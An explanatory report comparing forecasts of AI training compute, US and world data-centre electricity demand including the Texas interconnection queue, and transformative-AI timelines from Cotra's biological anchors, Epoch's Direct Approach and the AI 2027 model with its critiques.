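In *AI in 2030*, Epoch agrees that developers could exhaust public human-written text before 2027, but expects synthetic data to fill the gap. DeepSeek, for example, turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens to train R1 to reason. Nobody has shown that synthetic data works equally well in fields where answers are hard to check.

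Epoch expects the trend to continue mainly because it has lasted since 2010, through changes as large as the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Someone extrapolating the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest run of 2024 fairly accurately. Epoch also points out that companies had already planned much of the spending through 2028, and that AI developers' revenue would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if it kept tripling each year.

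Spending so far supports this. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But in June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined investment of five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies would then need to borrow, use savings or find other investors to keep spending at that pace.

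You's analysis also narrows the longer-term disagreement. He expects leading developers to use up the spare share of the world's chips within a few years. To keep their compute growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8% of current world output. You thinks such growth is possible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy. A run of around 10^29 FLOP by 2030 therefore still seems plausible, but continued fourfold growth is a poor default assumption for the following decade.

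### Use in planning

It is hard to name a law or regulation that depends on the 2 × 10^29 figure. The related power forecast has a more direct use, because the largest training runs help determine how much electricity a single site needs. A utility that expects a 5 GW customer has to plan power plants and transmission lines years in advance, and Epoch notes that new lines typically take about ten years. The utility needs a forecast of what companies will build and how likely they are to cancel. An estimate of the most they could build is useful mainly for testing whether the grid could meet the demand.

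## How much electricity data centres will use

US data centres used about 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's total. Forecasts published in 2026 put their use in 2030 at between 390 and 843 TWh. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres worldwide to use 950 TWh in 2030, while RAND has forecast that AI alone could need 327 gigawatts (GW). Part of this spread comes from differences in units and scope, and most of the rest comes from different views of how fast AI will grow. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the growth of computing since the 1990s.

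### Counting the equipment

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government research centre, makes its forecasts by counting equipment. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, did this in three steps:

1. They estimated how many servers were running each year from past shipments and the average life of a server.
2. They multiplied the number of servers by the average power each one draws, which depends on how hard it works and how much power it uses when idle.
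3. They added storage and network equipment, then multiplied the total by a factor for cooling and other losses in the building.

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that US data centres used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023. It projects that they will use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7–12% of forecast US electricity use. The low end combines the lowest assumptions about AI chip shipments, server use and cooling, and the high end combines the highest.

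In June 2026, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, extended the forecast to 2030 and added a central estimate of 649 TWh. Their central estimate for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the earlier range. They also changed one assumption at a time to see how much each one matters:

| Assumption | US use in 2030 (TWh) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
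| Central estimate | 649 | – |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 | −11% |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as Google's | 664 | +2% |
| AI chips last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | −9% |
| Servers that run AI models work harder and use more power when idle | 782 | +21% |
| All inputs at their lowest | 521 | −20% |
| All inputs at their highest | 843 | +30% |

The estimates depend most on how companies use the chips, and data on this are scarce. The central estimate assumes that by 2030, servers running AI models for users will work at 20% of their computing capacity on average. The 2024 report assumed 40%, and both figures come from conversations with industry experts. The central estimate also assumes that an idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum power, based on laboratory measurements. Some experts think the figure could reach 50% in commercial data centres, where operators keep servers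 ready to respond quickly. The highest case assumes only 30%, so its estimate of 843 TWh isn't an upper limit.

Smith and colleagues call the range from 521 to 843 TWh a "stress test" and think it unlikely that all the inputs would be at their extremes together, so it isn't a 90% interval either. If the four single changes are independent and equally extreme, they combine to a range of about 560 to 780 TWh. But the model leaves out some large uncertainties, such as technical breakthroughs, shortages of grid power and changes in regulation.

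Chip shipments are hard to forecast too. Market analysts have cut their estimates of 2030 AI chip shipments by as much as half while raising their estimates of revenue, because they now expect companies to buy fewer but more powerful and expensive chips. A forecast based on the number of chips would have fallen sharply for a reason that has little to do with electricity. The analysts therefore count future high-end chips as equivalents of Nvidia's B300, much as Epoch AI counts in H100e.

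### Converting the forecasts to common units

TWh measure the energy used in a year, while GW measure power at a given moment. A data centre that drew 1 GW all year would use 8.76 TWh. Real data centres draw less than their grid connection allows, because they need spare equipment and time for maintenance. Berkeley Lab assumes they draw 50% of the connection's capacity on average, so each GW of capacity corresponds to 4.38 TWh a year. This figure is rough because few operators publish the data.

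The table converts the main forecasts at this rate. The world total comes from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which also projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. Tech Jack Solutions' *IEA*, a secondary source, puts their 2030 use at about 465 TWh. RAND's figure comes from its *Policy Currents* (2025). EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, covers AI in the United States, and S&P Global reports that paper's forecast as more than 50 GW. Smith and colleagues cite the other EPRI forecast and the IEA's figure for the United States.

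| Forecast | Year | Scope | TWh a year | GW of capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley Lab (2024) | 2028 | US, all data centres | 325–580 | 74–132 |
| Berkeley Lab (2026), central estimate | 2030 | US, all data centres | 649 | 148 |
| EPRI (2026) | 2030 | US, all data centres | 390–800 | 89–183 |
| IEA (2025) | 2030 | US, all data centres | 430 | 98 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI (2025) | 2030 | US, AI only | 220 or more | 50 or more |
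| IEA (2026) | 2030 | World, all data centres | 950 | 217 |
| IEA (2026) | 2030 | World, AI-focused data centres | 465 | 106 |
| RAND (2025) | 2030 | World, AI only | 1,430 | 327 |

Converting between energy use and capacity matters most when comparing RAND with the IEA. The IEA's 950 TWh is an average draw of 108 GW, about a third of RAND's 327 GW, but RAND's figure is capacity. With both expressed as capacity, RAND's figure is 1.5 times the IEA's. RAND counts only AI, however, so the better comparison is with the IEA's 106 GW for AI-focused data centres, which gives a ratio of 3.1. The unadjusted figures give almost the same ratio only because the errors from ignoring units and scope cancel. If AI data centres used 80% of their capacity instead of 50%, the ratio would be 4.9.

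Data centres can use more electricity without needing more grid capacity. In Berkeley Lab's 782 TWh scenario, servers are used more heavily and electricity use is a fifth higher than in the central estimate, but the number of servers and the size of their grid connections are the same. A planner would therefore need to build the same number of power lines in both cases.

### How fast AI grows

Most of the remaining gap between RAND and the IEA comes from growth. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for digital technology, puts AI data centres at about 21 GW in 2025 and cites RAND's forecasts of 68 GW in 2027 and up to 327 GW in 2030. That is nearly 16-fold growth in five years, compared with threefold in the IEA's projection. RAND extrapolated exponential growth in the supply of AI chips and in training compute. The table shows where 21 GW would lead at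 other rates:

| Annual growth from 2025 | Basis for the rate | AI capacity in 2030 (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17% | Growth in electricity use of all data centres in 2025 (IEA) | 46 |
| 25% | IEA projection for AI-focused data centres | 63 |
| 50% | Growth in electricity use of AI-focused data centres in 2025 (IEA) | 159 |
| 73% | RAND's highest forecast | 327 |

RAND's growth rate is plausible by recent standards. Epoch AI's growth rates for chip capacity and energy efficiency imply that the power needed for new chips grows by about 80–100% a year. The disagreement is about whether such growth can last until 2030. The IEA considers very fast growth before 2030 less likely than it did a year earlier, citing slow grid connections, technology companies' growing need for outside funding, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that it expects to last through at least the end of 2027. It sees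 more room for growth after 2030. RAND's 327 GW is best treated as a forecast of the power AI would need if the exponential trend continued.

The EPRI and Epoch AI forecast of just over 50 GW of AI demand in the United States in 2030 now looks low because it starts from about 5 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's later estimates imply at least 14 GW by the end of that year. From 14 GW, demand would have to grow only 3.6-fold to reach 50 GW, instead of tenfold. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* explains that the estimate of total AI capacity draws on chip production, companies' investment and other groups' forecasts for data centres. A single training run might need 4–16 GW of that total.

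The IEA's forecast for the United States, 430 TWh, is a third below Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh, even though the two forecasts have the same scope and use similar methods. Smith and colleagues, who had newer shipment data, attribute the gap to assumptions about future chip and server shipments.

Berkeley Lab's forecast for the United States is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's world forecast. World use was about 415 TWh in 2024, so data centres outside the United States used roughly 223 TWh. If US use reaches 649 TWh and world use reaches 950 TWh, use elsewhere will grow by only 5% a year. That seems slow, so the US forecast may be too high or the world forecast too low.

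### The record of past forecasts

In 1999, Mark Mills and Peter Huber claimed in *Forbes* that computers and the internet would use half of US electricity within about a decade. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Berkeley Lab, and his colleagues checked the claim against data on how much power computers and network equipment drew, and found that Mills and Huber had greatly overestimated it. In 2006, data centres used about 61 TWh, or 1.5% of US electricity. Mills and Huber had also counted office computers and other equipment, but adding these still left the total far below half.

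US data centres roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, according to Shehabi and colleagues. Even a careful forecaster could have assumed that use would keep doubling every five years, which would have brought it to about 240 TWh in 2016. The actual figure was about 60 TWh. Use grew more slowly because companies moved their servers into large, efficient cloud data centres, improved cooling, and made each server do more work and waste less power when idle. Eric Masanet and colleagues found in 2020 that such gains had kept data centres' electricity use nearly flat in the 2010s, even though they did much more computing.

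Forecasters then expected the flat trend to continue. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report estimated that US data centres had used 70 TWh in 2014 and projected no growth through 2020 if current trends continued. Newer data put use at about 60 TWh in 2014 and 76 TWh in 2018, so the report's estimate for 2014 was too high and its projection for 2018 was too low. Use from 2018 to 2020 exceeded every scenario in the report because none included the rise of AI servers. US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, about 2.5 times the level projected through 2020.

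Forecasts made since the AI boom began have risen quickly. In May 2024, EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) set out four scenarios that differ only in how fast data centres grow:

| Annual growth to 2030 | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| 3.7% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 15% | 9.1% |

Data centres used about 4% of the total in 2023, or roughly 160 TWh, so the highest scenario implies a little over 400 TWh in 2030. EPRI's February 2026 range starts at 390 TWh, which is close to the top of the range it published less than two years earlier.

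Short-term forecasts have done better so far. According to *The IEA Weighs in* (currentclimatedp), the IEA reports that world data centre electricity use grew in line with its projections in 2025, and its central projection for 2030 has barely changed, from 945 to 950 TWh. Berkeley Lab's latest estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is at the low end of the range it published in December 2024. In the conference talk *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith (2025) explains that forecasts for the next three or four years can draw on chip orders and buildings under construction. Longer forecasts are much more speculative, especially for a particular region.

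Shehabi and colleagues cite research showing that electric utilities' forecasts have consistently overestimated both peak and average demand. They also describe a dispute in Georgia, where Microsoft accused the utility Georgia Power of counting data centres that hadn't yet chosen it as their supplier. Microsoft is a large buyer of electricity and has a stake in the dispute, but the same problem affects any forecast that treats developers' enquiries as future demand.

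### Requests to connect in Texas

Before a large data centre can connect to the grid, its developer files an interconnection request, and the grid operator studies whether the power lines and plants can support it. Pending requests form the interconnection queue. A developer who needs one site may file requests for several and build wherever power is available first. Others file before they have land, funding or a customer, because a place in the queue is itself valuable.

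In August 2026, more than 1,800 projects were in the queue to connect to the main Texas grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), with requests totalling about 474 GW. Mondaq's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement For Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that this is more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and that data centres account for about 90% of the requested capacity. The data centres' share, roughly 427 GW, is nearly three times the data-centre capacity that Berkeley Lab's central forecast implies for the United States in 2030, and more than RAND's highest forecast for AI worldwide.

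National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports how ERCOT provisionally sorted the requests in September for Batch Zero, its first joint study of many large projects:

| Category | Projects | GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base load (top tier) | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied load (second tier) | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

The three categories add up to 497 GW, slightly more than the August queue, but include far fewer projects, so the two counts must cover different requests. ERCOT excluded about 61% of the capacity it sorted. The Texas top tier alone equals 64% of the roughly 104 GW that data centres across the United States add between 2024 and 2030 in Berkeley Lab's central forecast. Either many of these projects will be late, smaller or cancelled, or the national forecast is too low. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June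 that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

The queue of grid connection requests is useful evidence of where developers want to build and how strong their interest is. Forecasting electricity use from it would require knowing what share of requests lead to a working data centre, how much of its requested power each centre uses, and when. Older projects are a weak guide to that share, because few were as large or had as many competitors.

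### How Texas responded

Texas had begun to discourage speculative requests before the queue reached this size. According to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026), the state's Senate Bill 6 requires developers to disclose duplicate requests and show that they control their site. Regulators also adopted a rule on which projects ERCOT may include in its demand forecast.

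To enter Batch Zero, most large projects also had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026 (Mondaq, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). A request for 1 GW requires $50 million, and requests for 1 GW at each of four sites require $200 million. This makes duplicate requests expensive, though a well-funded company may still find it worthwhile to reserve several sites. ERCOT previously studied large requests one by one and often had to repeat its work when a new project changed the assumptions for earlier ones.

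On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres in the interconnection process, and ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day. The auditors asked about each project's owners, power and water needs, tax breaks and effects on neighbours. The pause doesn't apply to data centres under construction that ERCOT had already approved, or to those that generate all their own power, according to KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). At the end of November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause.

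By 3 December, developers had responded for 95% of the projects in the audit, and ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings a week later. But the public may learn little about individual projects. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and the developers of only six had indicated they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Some developers didn't want to reveal their exact locations, so ERCOT offered to publish only the county. Outside forecasters may therefore have to rely on totals, unable to check which projects are duplicates.

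Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that officials warned the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has also promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office. Any forecast for Texas now depends on whether she keeps that promise and how long a moratorium would last.

### Who pays for a wrong forecast

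If a utility overestimates demand, it builds power lines and substations that stand partly unused, and households and other businesses normally pay for them through their rates. In Texas, competing companies build most of the power plants, so their investors would bear much of the loss on an unneeded plant. The IEA notes that data centres often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first and increase their use gradually, which makes overestimates likely even when every project goes ahead.

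Texas regulators have proposed a standard contract that would move more of the risk to data centres. According to the National Law Review, large customers would pay the full cost of their own connection and make non-refundable payments towards the transmission equipment that connects them. Their minimum bills would depend on the peak demand in their contract. If the minimum bill covered a hypothetical 80% of that demand, a data centre that contracted for 1,000 MW but used only 500 MW would pay for 800 MW of grid capacity. Other customers would have to cover 200 MW, instead of 500 MW without the minimum bill. The rule would also give developers a reason to request only what they expect to use, which would make future connection queues a better guide to actual demand.

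If the forecast is too low, data centres have to wait for power, and those that connect compete with other customers for a limited supply. This raises prices for everyone on the grid and makes shortages more likely. The IEA points out that more demand can lower prices where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share its fixed costs. Delays also cost developers money. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost projects up to $15 billion, or about $300 million per GW (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

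Some developers avoid the wait by building their own gas-fired plants. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of such plants to power data centres worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. It calculates that a data centre powered this way needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses. The electricity from these plants counts towards total data centre demand, but the grid may never have to supply it. In that case, a utility that planned directly from a national forecast would build too much.

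Berkeley Lab doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, so they are more useful to grid planners for testing a plan than for choosing its size. The draft Texas contract would allow some later adjustment by letting ERCOT reassign a customer's transmission capacity in certain circumstances.

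## When computing power might suffice for transformative AI

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) estimated when a developer could afford enough compute to train "transformative AI". Her model gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Replacing a few of her inputs with a panel's forecasts moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090. But by 2026, even 2050 looked too late to many people in the field, mainly because algorithms had improved much faster than Cotra assumed.

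### Why Open Philanthropy wanted dates

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview by Filan (2021), Cotra defined it more precisely as AI that would make the world economy double every 2.5 years (growth of about 32% a year) instead of every 25.

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky had put the probability at 10% or more by 2036. If there was a good case for that estimate, Open Philanthropy would spend more on AI risk relative to other causes. It could also make narrower bets, because existing companies and model designs would probably still matter. If transformative AI was at least 30 years away, Cotra would have favoured slower investments, such as broad education programmes and work with high school students.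 The decision therefore depended more on the early part of the distribution than on the median.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra asked readers not to spread the report's main charts on social media, because the numbers were still in flux and weren't Open Philanthropy's official view.

### The six anchors

Cotra started from the human brain, the best available example of general intelligence. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s. It has roughly 10^15 synapses, each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing counts as one to ten operations. Cotra assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as much computing power as the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, even though the model could be somewhat less capable than a person.

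Estimating how much compute it takes to train such a model is harder. Cotra used six estimates, or "biological anchors", and gave each a weight. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary she gave feedback on.

| Anchor | Training compute is similar to | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | What a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
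| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

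The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all six are far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performing about 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 in that time. Cotra's median estimate is 10,000 times higher, partly because human designs are inefficient and partly because some existing models had already used nearly 10^24 FLOP without being transformative.

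For the three horizon anchors, training compute is the computation per second of experience, times the horizon, times the number of training examples. The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved the model. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 follow-up, quotes the report's median of 22 trillion examples. Combining that median with 10^16 FLOP per second of experience and the middle of each horizon range gives 7 × 10^30, 7 × 10^33 and 7 × 10^36 FLOP. The last two are fairly close to the values in the table. The first is well below its value there, but in the interview Cotra put the low end of these anchors at roughly 10^31.

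The horizon alone can therefore change the estimate of the compute needed by a factor of a billion, and Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty. Her full distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

### From compute to dates

Cotra then estimated how much compute a developer could afford each year. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

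The result for 2050 can be checked roughly by hand:

1. In 2022, Cotra put the amount of compute a dollar would buy in 2025 at 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. She had raised her estimate because new chips were 2–3 times as fast, large buyers paid 2–3 times less, and utilisation had risen from a third to a half. Undoing these changes gives about 4 × 10^17 for the 2020 version, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP.
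2. By 2050, prices fall by a factor of 1,000, spending rises about 500-fold to the GDP limit, and algorithms improve about 300-fold.
3. The total is equivalent to 6 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

That is about twice the medium-horizon anchor. The three lower anchors together have a weight of 30%, and half of the medium-horizon weight adds 15%. The total of 45% is very close to the model's 46%.

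The model's probability reached 10% by 2031, five years before Karnofsky's date, so it supported Open Philanthropy's existing bet. But the model forecasts when the compute will be affordable, not when someone will build the system. Cotra thought it overstated the chances of transformative AI in the near term, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and understated them in the long term, because researchers would find other routes.

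### The panel's inputs in Cotra's model

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts about several quantities close to Cotra's inputs. Hadshar worked with the institute on *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and left the rest, including the anchors, unchanged.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
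| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(The 2.5 years for spending is the value in the model's spreadsheet. Cotra's two-year doubling applies to 2025–2040, after which growth slows.)

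With the median answers, the probability fell to 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. Spending growth made the largest difference. A cost of $35 million that doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $300 million in 2050, while Cotra's model allows roughly $500 billion.

The superforecasters' spending forecast proved too low almost at once. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 had already cost $60 million. Many panellists had multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Some thought training costs had levelled off at about $10 million, and others expected technology companies to cut back.

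Their faster algorithmic progress did little to offset this, probably in part because Cotra's model limits total algorithmic progress, and faster progress reaches that limit sooner without raising it. The panel's question was also narrower than Cotra's, covering only image classification. Hadshar tested an adjustment for this, but it barely changed the results.

Hadshar also ran the model with the panel's most aggressive and most conservative answers, which gave 32% and 7% by 2050, and treated this range as a 90% interval. But combining the extremes for price, spending and algorithms makes the range too wide for that. If the three were independent and equally important, it would be closer to a 99.6% interval. The range also leaves out uncertainty about the anchors, which accounts for most of the total.

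### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) bases its estimate on measurements of language models instead of the brain. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method. A judge reads a text and has to decide whether a scientist or an AI model wrote it. The better the model imitates scientists, the more text the judge needs to be 90% sure. Epoch uses a scaling law, a measured relationship between a model's compute and its performance, to predict how much compute a model would need to pass as human for the length of a scientific paper. It assumes that such a model could automate science.

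Two inputs in this calculation are judgements. One is how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect judge to recognise a machine. In chess, for example, if a perfect judge needs 25 moves and a person needs ten times as many, the machine can play for 250 moves, longer than most games, before the person is sure. The other is how long the model has to remain convincing. Convergence Analysis found that the forecast is fairly sensitive to both.

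Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute also put the panel's inputs into this model. Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals, and the panel's are 90% intervals.

| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
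| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth again had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch's range for spending growth, widened to a 90% interval, is about 27–101%, so the different interval widths don't explain the gap. At 6–11% annual growth, the cost of a training run would rise from $35 million in 2024 to $51–65 million in 2030, about what the largest run cost in 2023.

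Convergence Analysis reports a median of 2033 for Epoch's inputs, while Hadshar reports 2036, an average of five runs of the simulation. Hadshar's tables also give two ranges for Epoch's algorithmic progress, 1.6- to 4.5-fold and 2.2- to 5.6-fold, so the default settings may have changed. This three-year difference is small compared with the 29 years between the results for Epoch and the superforecasters.

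### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She chose a slower rate because it seemed harder to make progress on a general system than on a single test where many researchers were trying to improve results.

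Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls this the main error in an otherwise impressively accurate model. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's assumptions, and those of a 2023 successor model by Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson assumed algorithmic progress of about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch's figure was 3-fold. Including growth in physical compute, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 230. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model puts human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043.

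But threefold isn't a settled figure either. Other estimates are much higher, largely because they measure different things:

- The threefold estimate is for language models and measures the compute needed to predict text equally well.
- If the yardstick is what models can do more broadly, better training data and post-training count as well. Epoch AI has put progress at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.
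- Estimates of 16- to 60-fold are for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match something a leading model can already do. Latecomers know that the goal is achievable, and they can copy methods and train on the leader's outputs.

For each of these rates, the third column of the table gives the time until a model trained with 10^23 FLOP can match one that needs 10^25 today. The last column gives the year in which the largest training run would reach Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. It assumes that the largest run used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025 (Epoch's estimate for Grok-3), that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and that algorithms have improved at the rate in that row since 2020.

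| Yearly algorithmic progress | Compute needed halves every | 10^25 FLOP falls to 10^23 in | Medium-horizon anchor affordable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | Never | 2039 |
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 2.6 years | 18 years | 2036 |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 4.2 years | 2030 |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 2.6 years | 2028 |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 1.7 years | 2026 |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 1.1 years | Before 2025 |

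The right estimate for a law with a fixed training-compute threshold depends on the law's purpose. If regulators worry that a known dangerous ability will spread, the catch-up rate matters most. At 16- to 60-fold a year, a developer could reproduce the abilities of a model at the EU's 10^25 threshold with 1% of the compute in less than two years. If they want to identify the most advanced models in advance, the slower rates are more relevant. Even with threefold progress a year, a model trained just below the threshold two years from now would perform like one trained with nine times as much compute today.

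The catch-up rate is a poor input for forecasting transformative AI, because there is no existing system to catch up with. The last row shows that at 60-fold a year, developers would have passed the medium-horizon anchor before 2025. Transformative AI hasn't followed, so either that rate doesn't apply to new abilities or the anchor is too low.

The last column also leaves out Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. If algorithms could never become more than 1,000 times as efficient as in 2020, the medium-horizon anchor could not be reached until late 2033, however quickly they improved. Correcting only the yearly rate in her model would therefore move the date less than the table shows.

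### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors had 2027 as their median forecast, but they presented it as plausible and published a Monte Carlo simulation to support it. The simulation forecasts the arrival date of the first "superhuman coder", an AI system that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

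One of its two methods extrapolates "time horizons", as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that a system succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The simulation starts from 15 minutes in 2025, with a doubling time of about 4.5 months, and calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, put the required horizon at 10 years of work, and the other put it at 1.5 months. The simulation then adds time for the system to become cheap and subtracts time because AI speeds up AI research.

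Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, where the doubling time stays the same, and about 40% to a faster curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the writer titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out that the faster curve becomes infinite on a fixed date. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, and the sum of the whole infinite series is

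4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

After 45 months, the horizon has doubled infinitely many times, whatever its starting point. The table compares the two curves for several starting points and targets, using 2,000 working hours a year and no adjustment for faster research.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Exponential curve | Faster curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
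| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 minutes | 1 trillion years | 53 | 20 years | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 20 years | 45 months |

A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, too short for a system to do anything useful. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

METR's data affect the date because they inform the estimate of the doubling time. With a doubling time of 9 months instead of 4.5, the faster curve becomes infinite after 90 months. But the date depends just as much on the 10%, which was fixed in the original simulation and had little evidence behind it. For a target of 10 years, changing the 10% to 5% moves the date from 37 to 51 months, and changing it to 15% moves the date to 28 months.

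The AI 2027 team argued that a faster curve was plausible because METR's latest data showed faster growth, and because going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal replied that a recent speed-up is weak evidence for this particular curve, and that AI systems have far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from.

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew one argument for the faster curve and agreed that its exact form was fairly arbitrary, but they considered their model the least bad one available. They still thought superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility, and put the chance above 10% even with no built-in acceleration. Lifland's revised version, from June 2025, included uncertainty about the 10% shortening of each doubling time. Its medians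 were 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model has to match past data. Titotal's demand for a close match seems too strict for a forecast of something that has never happened. But the objection to the curve doesn't depend on that demand, since a model that hardly responds to its starting point is a problem even without past data to compare it with. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic reply to titotal, another modeller reports setting the probability of the faster curve to about zero before reading the critique.

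The team has since moved its forecasts later than the dates in the story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* gives Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding as 2029 and Lifland's as the early 2030s. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the team reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

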